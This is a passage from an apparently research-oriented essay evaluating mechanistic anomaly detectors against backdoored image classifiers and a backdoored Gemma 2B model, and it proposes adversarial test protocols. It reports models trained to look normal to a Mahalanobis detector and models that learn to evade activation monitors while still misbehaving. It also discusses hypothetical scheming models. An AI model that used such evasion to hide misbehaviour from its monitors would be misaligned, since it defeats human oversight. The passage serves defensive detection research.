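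One set of experiments tested defences against seven kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, using four datasets. A defence's score rises when it blocks the attack and falls when it reduces accuracy, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the best new online method averaged 0.93 and the best earlier defence 0.83. When 0.1% was poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The thresholds for the new method and two rival detectors were those that gave the best test results, which a real defender couldn't know in advance.

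They also planted backdoors in Gemma 2B, a small language model, that made it reply with the same hostile sentence whenever the trigger was present:

| Planted anomaly | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag, in a model trained to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

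This is a large improvement on activation detectors, but anyone reading the replies could have recognised these anomalies, whereas MAD is meant for cases where the output looks good. The image tests are closer to those cases because the model gives a triggered picture the same label as a real aeroplane.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. This is far from ARC's goal of a detector that needs about as much compute as running the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less compute. The method also partly depends on clean trusted data. When triggered cases made up 5% of the trusted data for one image model, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic score, and from 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that compares images class by class.

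They give a theoretical reason to expect wider success. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would reveal the damage to normal results. This argument isn't a theorem about real networks. They checked its assumptions on a network with about 12,500 weights, where the quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to work was 1.15. A schemer that used the same planning ability for honest and dishonest answers might not separate the two as clearly.

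### Failing a test counts for more than passing one

Let $V(d, m)$ again be the probability that detector $d$ beats model $m$. If $m_0$ is the model in an experiment, then

$$\min_m V(d,m) \;\le\; V(d, m_0).$$

An experiment can therefore show that a detector fails in the worst case, but not that it works there. Llama wasn't trying to hide its quirk about sentiment, so a detector that misses it can't be reliable against an adversary, who could use the same kind of anomaly or one that is better hidden. But a near-perfect score on addition is little evidence that the detector would catch a model that had a reason to look normal.

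This is evidence against particular detectors, not against MAD as a whole. None of the detectors above uses an explanation in ARC's sense, and a detector that did might succeed where they fail.

Only one of these experiments tested a detector against a model trained to evade it. In that experiment, shown in the last row of the table for Gemma, the model had learned to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, which scored only 0.660. Keenan and colleagues' method scored 1.000, and they call it invariant to this attack, but the training didn't target their method, so the result doesn't show how it would do against a model trained to defeat it. EleutherAI tested its detectors on images altered to fool a classifier, but not to fool the detectors as well. Its Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

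Research has found that models optimised against a monitor of their internal activity can learn to look normal to it while still misbehaving. Cases where a model evades a monitor of its written reasoning are less relevant to mechanistic anomaly detection, because such a monitor doesn't inspect the model's mechanisms.

Models with planted quirks also may not resemble the models people worry about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to reveal the domain. All the quirky and backdoored language models described above came from narrow fine-tuning. Individual anomalies can still be hard to find in such models, as they were in Llama, but a mechanism that developed slowly during ordinary training might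 leave fainter traces.

### Letting the attacker move second

An experiment designed for the worst case would make the defender commit first:

1. The defender publishes the whole detection algorithm, including its alarm threshold, its computing budget and the rules for choosing trusted data.
2. Attackers who have read it each produce a model and some inputs on which the model gives a good-looking output for a bad reason.
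3. The defender runs the algorithm on each model without changing it.
4. Judges count misses and false alarms, including alarms about harmless but unfamiliar inputs, and report the worst result instead of the average.

The attackers would have to be limited to models that training could plausibly produce, because the theorem about obfuscated circuits already shows how an attacker who can submit any program could win. Under this limit, a single clear loss would refute the claim that a detector works in the worst case. Withstanding many skilled attackers would be much better evidence for that claim than any score so far, though a model more capable than the attackers might still evade the detector in a way they missed.

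Judges would also need to know that the bad reason actually caused the output. In the comments on a list of possible MAD experiments by Erik Jenner and his collaborators, one reader suggested adding text to a prompt to make a model answer "170" to any sum, then asking it for 78 + 92. The answer would be correct but wouldn't come from adding. Jenner liked the idea, but noted that when the answer is correct, it may be hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed to it.

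A backdoor attacker trains the model to misbehave on the trigger, whereas a schemer's first serious misbehaviour would come without that training. Jenner and his collaborators suggest that inputs altered to fool a model, or cases in which a misleading pattern from training stops holding, might be better stand-ins for a schemer. They also want tests that use mechanisms already present in ordinary models. These may be more realistic than planted backdoors, but they still differ from a schemer because the model was trained to show the behaviour being tested. A research agenda by awestover describes one possible design, in which characters in the trusted stories scream only when the model thinks they are scared. The experimenter builds an explanation from those stories and checks that it fails on a story in which the model has a character scream from excitement. A classifier trained on labelled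 examples of both kinds wouldn't be a fair substitute, because nobody would have labelled examples of a betrayal before it happened.

Jenner and his collaborators acknowledge that any test with known answers may be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and that it might be hard to tell whether it is. They suggest using many tests, each isolating a different difficulty, and attacking the detectors to make the tests harder.
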